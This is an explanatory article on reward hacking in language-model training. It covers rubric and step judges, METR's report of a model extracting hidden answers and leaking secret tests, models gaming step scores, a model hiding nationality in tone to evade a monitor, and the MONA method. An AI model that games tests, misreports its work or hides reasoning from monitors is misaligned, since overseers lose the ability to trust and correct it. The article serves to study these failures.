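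Engineers now often score open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared a cheap judge used for training with a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. The stronger judge graded the answers every 20 training steps. The cheap judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's rose and then fell. On a set of difficult health questions, the gap between them widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

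The stronger judge's scores fell while the weaker judge's rose, so the weaker judge wasn't merely too generous by a fixed amount. The researchers acknowledged, though, that the stronger judge might also make mistakes that change as the system's answers change. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this risk by using three leading models from different families and accepting a criterion as met only if all three agree. Such a strict panel gives lower scores from the start, so whether the gap grows is more informative than its size.

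### What a perfect maximiser would do

The systems in these experiments did worse at their tasks but didn't cause disasters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome reward would cause one.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on how few outages there are and whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change to the software accepted.

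To turn this into a theorem, Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes acts more or less at random, so it achieves little and does little damage. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward does much worse, because it rearranges the world to serve a goal that nobody has. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two baselines.

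To keep a perfect maximiser above the threshold, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ *D*/*p*

*D* is larger when the arbitrary maximiser does worse relative to the threshold. Each outcome has an average chance, across the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these averages. A small *p* raises the requirement because a proxy that identifies only one safe outcome is useless if the agent can't bring it about, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

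Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the arbitrary maximiser's average result plus half its standard deviation is 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is a lot but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because specifying a single outcome in the coding example might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

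The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know how the world works and find the behaviour that maximises the proxy exactly. The true reward must depend only on the outcome and be unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. The value of one outcome must also give no information about the value of any other. This is clearly false of real preferences, since someone who hates one blackout will hate the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement would probably stay very large. But the groups' values are still unrelated to each other, so training a proxy can't produce a general rule that covers many groups at once.

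They also proved that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than the agent that knows nothing, however little information engineers can supply. This supports stopping early, but engineers can't work out from it which proxy to use or when to stop.

### Correct answers that still teach cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest answers to test whether bad scoring is to blame for reward hacking, which would then disappear if engineers could reliably catch every cheat.

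Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, coding problems with some tests. One test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. To pass every test, the model had to add a special case that returned the wrong answer for one input, which the researchers counted as a hack. They also told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With these instructions, it hacked 28% of the time.

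To remove the hacks, the researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, filtered out remaining hacks with an AI judge, and checked the result by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 honest answers. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original instruction and another on the same answers without it, as if the model had written them in response to a neutral request.

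Both copies then attempted new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than before, but the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though every final answer it had learned from was honest.

The reasoning before the answers probably explains this. It mentioned the tests in half of the training examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered adding a special case, then decided to write the correct program first. Training on such an example reinforces the thought of cheating as well as the decision not to cheat. With the instruction removed, the model also learned to reason this way without being asked.

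The researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to see whether the effect was specific to that model. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before the training. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. When a model already reasons about cheating, the reasoning in the training data may affect it less than the honest answers do.

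Several readers pointed out that training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, would be a better test of this explanation, and Azarbal agreed. The effect also came from a single kind of coding problem and an instruction that encouraged cheating. Azarbal and colleagues said the effect was almost certainly not the reason leading models hack their rewards today. But the experiment shows that a perfect check of the final answers doesn't guarantee honest behaviour, because training also strengthens whatever led to them.

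### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to hack its rewards in training, by cheating on tests, also misbehaved in other ways. One possible reason is that some of the reasoning behind reward hacking, such as working out how somebody will check the work, is useful for many other kinds of deception.

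The study also found that a technique called *inoculation prompting* reduced the wider misbehaviour. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), engineers change the training instructions to explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. The model then learns to associate an exploit with permission to use it rather than with its ordinary work. Azarbal and colleagues did roughly the opposite. An instruction had led their model to consider cheating, and removing that instruction taught the model to consider cheating without it.

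Telling a model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from leading to wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it with rewards on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by exiting before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

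*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. A model might then pass an ordinary safety test, leading engineers to think the problem is solved, and still misbehave when a request resembles its training.

### How cheating affects the measurement of AI

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a system can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

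METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

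| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of them reliable. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly. If cheating counts as success, the estimate partly measures how well the model cheats.

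METR's evaluation doesn't show why the model cheated. METR didn't experiment with the model's training, and it noted that the wording of the tasks and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured by how easy the cheating was to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The amount of detected cheating is another proxy, and engineers who train models to reduce it could make it misleading too.

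### Whether a trained system seeks reward

Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that deliberately maximises its reward. Many people describe reinforcement learning this way, and textbooks often say the agent aims to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, who worked on the experiment with honest answers, had argued against this view in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022).

Turner starts the argument by noting that the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. The robot doesn't need to think about the button for this to happen. If it later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened tidying rather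 than button-pressing.

Turner argued that training selects equally for any motivation that goes with getting reward, in reply to the objection that selecting systems that get a lot of reward should produce systems that want it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about food, friends and children than about how many descendants they have.

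Some mathematical theorems show that a learning algorithm will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward if it explores every option thoroughly. Turner pointed out that real systems don't explore this thoroughly. Similarly, someone who has never taken cocaine doesn't travel across the world for it, however rewarding it might be.

Turner didn't rule out reward-seeking. If a system is already thinking about reward when it succeeds, training can strengthen those thoughts. This matters for language models, which are trained on a lot of text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed that case. He has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly because of this earlier training, though he still doesn't expect it to be the usual result.

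Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, agreed that it isn't true by definition that AI systems seek reward, and that anyone who expects them to must argue for it. But he thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, and gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that hacked the tests for its code. He was unsure how strategic such behaviour would become.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took a stronger position, by Turner's account of a talk and a conversation afterwards. Turner understood him to say that trained systems will by default try to maximise reward even in situations unlike their training. Another commenter suspected a misunderstanding, because training does search for behaviour that earns more reward, whether or not the resulting system seeks reward. Turner didn't think that explained the disagreement, but he found Bengio's position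 unclear by the end.

During training, the two views often predict the same behaviour, because a system with habits that earn reward acts much like one that is trying to earn it. Their predictions differ once the measure no longer matches the goal.

| Situation after training | A system with habits that reward strengthened | A system that seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the measure has changed, but gets no more training | Mostly continues as before | Switches to whatever now raises the measure |
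| A new exploit becomes possible | Uses it if it resembles something it has practised | Looks for it and uses it as soon as it can |
| It knows that nobody is scoring its work | Mostly continues as before | May stop doing the task properly |
| It must choose between the task without the reward and the reward without the task | Does the task | Takes the reward |

If Turner is right, drift caused by changed circumstances leaves a system with outdated habits. A tidying robot, for example, keeps collecting rubbish by the old rules until somebody retrains it. Drift caused by new exploits takes longer, because the system has to stumble on each exploit and be rewarded for it, so engineers who watch early training have a chance to intervene. If a system instead seeks reward, every gap in the measure becomes dangerous once the system can find it. Fixing known exploits would then do little good, and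 the system would behave more like the maximiser in the theorem.

Most of the evidence so far fits two explanations. A model that searches for hidden tests might be pursuing a high score, or training might have strengthened its habit of looking for tests. The experiment with honest answers fits the second explanation better, because the model hacked more after training in which no hack had succeeded. It is hard to explain that increase as the model learning how to get reward. But that training consisted of imitating selected answers, so the result is weak evidence of what long reinforcement learning would produce.

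Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably takes the reward when it must choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. An experiment could offer trained systems that choice. It would need many kinds of task, because a broad enough habit, such as always finding out how the work will be checked, could look like reward-seeking in any one of them.

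## Whether judging an AI system's steps avoids the problem

Training on outcomes rewards a right answer however the system reached it. An obvious remedy is to check the steps as well, much as Ought recommended in 2022. Whether this helps depends on who or what checks them and how the training algorithm uses the scores.

### How a step gets a score

A *process reward model* is an AI model that estimates how likely each step of a solution is to be correct. Suppose 16 of 64 rabbits are young, and a language model has to work out what percentage that is.

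| Step | Correct? | Estimated probability that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The young rabbits are 16/64 of the total. | Yes | 0.98 |
| Crossing out the 6 in both numbers gives 1/4. | No | 0.10 |
| 1/4 is 25%. | Yes | 0.95 |

The answer is right, so an outcome reward gives this solution full marks. But the second step works only by coincidence. The same trick would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. A process reward model that gave the invented probabilities above would score the whole solution at 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.09.

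Engineers can use such scores for best-of-*n* sampling, which needs no further training, or to train the language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula, which sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of its estimated probability. The three steps then get rewards of −0.02, −2.30 and −0.05, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the faulty step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, though, credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, because an early step may set up a later success. The first step above therefore gets −2.37, although nothing is wrong with it. Over many attempts this mostly evens out, since other solutions start the same way and continue correctly. But crediting later rewards also means a system can gain from a step that scores badly, or no better than the alternatives, if that step makes later rewards easier to get.

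The process reward model has to learn from labelled examples. Having people label them is expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several attempts to avoid the cost. One of these, Math-Shepherd, has a language model continue from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In the rabbit example, the crossing-out would score well, because almost every continuation from 1/4 will reach 25%. A process reward model trained on such labels still depends on outcomes, even though it scores individual steps.

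### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often people found a mistake in the reasoning when the final answer was right.

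One model started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were correct. Another learned to imitate human-written worked solutions. In the first two rows below, each model wrote 96 solutions and took the most common answer. In the other rows, a reward model helped choose among the 96.

| Training | Reward model that helps to choose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
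|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

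The first two models gave about the same number of wrong final answers, but the one trained only on answers seems to have reasoned badly more often. In one solution it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. The size of the difference is uncertain. If a mistake counts only when both raters agree on it, the rate of faulty reasoning is 7.9% for the model trained only on answers and 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

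This also compares rewarding answers with imitating people, which isn't quite the same as rewarding steps. The last two rows come closer to testing that, because both models started from imitation and then trained on scores from a reward model. Scoring the steps made no clear difference there.

The reason seems to be that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had been trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that this happened because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. They warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. A system rewarded for user satisfaction, by contrast, might raise its reward by manipulating the user.

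A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on a larger scale at OpenAI, using models based on GPT-4 and a harder problem set called MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems with a language model and used a reward model to pick one. The step-trained model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-trained model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, the scores were 72.9% for the step-trained model, 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

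The two reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller, fairer experiment. They trained smaller models on identical solutions, labelled by their best step-trained model instead of by people. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data tested. Both kinds of label showed whether a solution contained a mistake, but step labels also showed where the first one was. The researchers argued that this made credit assignment easier, which explained the better results.

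Both experiments used models that are now outdated. Lightman and colleagues also graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone, so they didn't count how many had faulty reasoning, and they never trained a language model on the scores. Choosing the best of 1,860 finished solutions puts some optimization pressure on a reward model, but training can put on much more.

### What happens when models train on step scores

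*ScalePRM* (2025) reports two ways in which language models exploited scores for their steps during training. Some versions of the reward included the fraction of steps that the judge considered correct, so the models learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, 75% of its steps are correct. Splitting the correct part into nineteen steps raises the figure to 95% without fixing the mistake.

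In another version, the researchers divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps. The models responded by putting the whole solution into a single step, which earned the full reward if it passed. Both this formula and the other one, which produced needlessly long solutions, were meant to encourage sound reasoning. Both exploits appeared in versions without a penalty on steps. The same study found a cruder exploit that didn't involve steps. Models added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the judge graded that problem instead and gave it a perfect score.

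*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the model being trained was itself a judge. It wrote critiques of answers and received a process reward when they resembled critiques written by people. At first, the reward depended on how many of the human critic's points the model covered. The model learned to write a huge number of critiques, since an extra one could never lower the score. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points. This worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

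The researchers dealt with the repetition by telling the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first. This kind of repair works only for exploits that somebody has noticed, and the researchers noticed this one because they were still measuring outcomes.

Step judges also have trouble with material unlike what they were trained on. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a 2024 study found that existing process reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. This matters for training because an improving system will attempt harder problems and write solutions unlike those its judge has seen. DeepSeek's researchers gave up on such judges partly because the judges would have needed repeated retraining.

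Most of the proposed repairs in 2025 and 2026 try to tie the judge to something harder to fool:

- *LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The labels are reliable, but the judge that learns from them reads ordinary language and can still make mistakes of its own.
- *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks, for instance that a step takes in and produces the right kind of data. It points out that a learned step judge brings back the weaknesses that engineers removed when they began to check final answers by program.
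- The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for programming tasks that makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the code runs. It also lists PRIME, which works out rewards for the steps from the outcomes of many attempts, so nobody has to label any steps.

The last two methods depend on outcomes again. A model can no longer be rewarded for impressive reasoning that leads nowhere, but it can earn reward by exploiting flaws in the tests. Programmed checks avoid that problem but cover only what a program can express. Even then, they may check less than they seem to. A program that compared the two fractions in the rabbit example would accept the crossing-out, because 16/64 does equal 1/4, even though the reason given is wrong.

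### A judgement of a step is also a proxy

The commenter who argued from causal distance wanted rewards close to the agent's choice. A step score is about as close as a reward can get, so luck has little effect on it. But the score can still be distorted, because the judge's opinion of a step can differ in several ways from what the engineers want.

The judge may be wrong. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then puts a random ball into hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. The solution gives 5/30 because it includes only one way to swap each colour. The correct answer is 10/30, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and could return either. The process reward model accepted the mistaken step. People make such mistakes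 too, and the labellers on that project only had to match the researchers' labels on 75% of the test questions to be hired.

A step can also be correct but useless. Early in the project, labellers rated several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from one picked at random from those they rated best. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. Rewarding correctness alone would encourage more such steps.

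The judge sees only what the model writes. Uesato and colleagues noted that most of a model's reasoning happens inside its neural network and that the written steps need not represent it. Rewarding good written steps therefore partly rewards the model for writing well.

None of this makes step scores worse than outcome scores, and in mathematics they may well be less distorted. But Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable proxies applies to step scores too, because the algorithm still maximises their total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that if the judge rewards steps that look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

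### Mistaking the means for the end

Even a judge who correctly identifies every useful step can cause problems. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied rewards that give some credit for reaching a state that is valuable only for what it can lead to.

Their main example has three states, which can be described as stages of a hunt. A hunter searches for a deer, which takes 98 days on average and is worth nothing. She then spends a cold day lying in wait, which is worth −1. The next day she takes the deer, which is worth 100, and starts searching again. Hunting like this is worth 99 every 100 days on average, or 0.99 a day.

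The tribe knows that lying in wait leads to deer, so it rewards the hunter with 5 for each day she does it. If she goes on taking deer, she earns 105 every 100 days, or 1.05 a day. But if she lies in wait and never takes the deer, she earns 5 a day. Taking it would send her back to searching for three months. A program that maximises the reward will therefore have her lie in the cold forever, at a real loss of 1 a day, the worst possible result in this example.

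A reward of 5 is small next to 100, and anything above about 1.01 would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues express the mixture as:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state is roughly how much reward can be expected to follow from it, compared with the average. They proved that in their example even a small β produces the worst result if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

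The paper is mostly about how a reward model can learn this mistake from people, though engineers might also make it by hand when they reward progress. A common way to train a reward model is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The training method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips, but they also think about what will happen next, so they prefer the clip in which the hunter has found a deer. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, the reward model then learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

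Something like this has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. A program trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because the learned reward was high near the top. In an older case, a program controlling a bicycle earned rewards for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it.

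The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem mainly where a valuable result is hard to repeat but the useful step before it is easy to repeat. They don't discuss process reward models, but a language model that pads its solution with tiny correct steps does something similar, because it collects credit for progress without reaching a better result.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how engineers who design rewards by hand can reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. In the simplest version, the tribe gives the hunter a reward of 5 when she reaches her hiding place and takes it back when she leaves, so waiting earns her nothing extra. Their method is harder to apply when the reward comes from human judgements that mix means and ends to an unknown degree.

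### Approval that ignores the results

The hunter gets stuck because the algorithm adds up her rewards over many days. If she cared only about each day's score, she would take the deer, since 100 is more than 5. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into the training method mentioned earlier, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what counts towards each step:

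- ordinary reinforcement learning: this step's reward + all later rewards
- MONA: this step's reward + the overseer's approval of this step

The optimisation is short-sighted (myopic) because later rewards don't count. The foresight comes from the overseer, who approves each step based on how useful they expect it to be and must do so without looking at what it led to. A system can then learn long plans, but only if their steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

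MONA targets what the researchers call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early step has to set up a later one. They tested it in three small environments, and in each they gave ordinary training the same scores for individual steps as MONA.

In the first environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected answer, and then a poor program that passed them.

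Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for quality. The experiment gave this score a weight of 0.1, so either kind earns 0.09. If the program then passes half of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.59 for thorough tests and 1.09 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.09 in both cases. Because MONA rewards both kinds equally, it relies on the model already tending to write decent tests. In the experiment, MONA's models earned less reward than the others but wrote better programs, according to a separate set of tests.

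In the second environment, which simulated loan decisions, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced models that never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone. For example, a Welsh teacher's expenses were described as leaving her in a good position, while the little that an otherwise identical English teacher had left was described as a concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the decisions changed. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

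The third was a simple grid in which a program, watched by a camera, had to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with a box and score twice. In the neural-network version, it did so in 91.5% of attempts, according to the researchers' released data. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never did so and behaved as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

Scoring the steps prevented reward hacking in the three environments only when later rewards didn't flow back to earlier steps. This is awkward for the argument about causal distance. The commenter feared that a reward would lose its influence on the way back to an early choice, but here the reward kept its influence, and that led to the hacking.

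A system trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts in a game it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually spot and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, a model could still write a program that recognised its own tests and returned the expected answers.

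Whether judging steps avoids the problem depends mostly on how the overseer judges them. When the researchers based approval in the loan environment on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden signals came back. This is a problem for the cheap labels that Math-Shepherd and similar methods produce, because they also score a step by generating what follows it. Farquhar and colleagues list such methods among those that MONA can't use.

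It is also unclear how well MONA works when the overseer is itself a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with models that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath attributes the poor performance to training for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because the program rarely got a box into the hole, it had little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about safety either way.

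A judge that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to hide a bad plan instead of dropping it. The loan environment is an unclear example of this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone, so the penalty can't have caused the behaviour there.

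### Comparing how fast the two rewards drift

The best hint that step scores stay reliable for longer comes from Lightman and colleagues' easiest problems. As the number of solutions to choose from grew, the outcome-trained reward model did slightly worse, while the step-trained model did not, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the outcome-trained model rated highly. But neither model was tested on a language model that was learning from its scores.

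A proper test would start with one language model and one set of solutions. Researchers would train two judges on those solutions, spending the same amount of expert time on labels for each. One judge would learn only whether each solution was sound, and the other would also learn where the first mistake was. The researchers would then train copies of the language model on each judge's scores, and continue well after the results seemed good enough. Every so often, they would check the final answers and have experts or a proof checker examine the reasoning. Neither check could influence the training.

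Gao and colleagues' method would make the results comparable. If step rewards drift from the goal more slowly, the true quality of the solutions should peak after the model has moved further from its starting point, and then fall more gently. Plotting the same results against training time would also help, because step scores give more feedback and may simply move the model faster.

Each judge would need two versions of the training, one that passes later rewards back to earlier steps and one that doesn't. Otherwise a benefit of short-sighted training could look like a benefit of judging steps. Where the answers are known, another group should train on a plain program that checks them, since most engineers wouldn't use a learned judge of outcomes there.

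Testing only on mathematics wouldn't settle the question, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer there, so rewarding steps and rewarding answers mostly agree. The researchers should repeat the test on tasks where bad behaviour can raise the measured result, such as programming with incomplete tests or advising users who rate the advice. If step rewards stay useful for longer on those tasks too, their advantage doesn't depend on problems where honest work is already the easiest way to score well.
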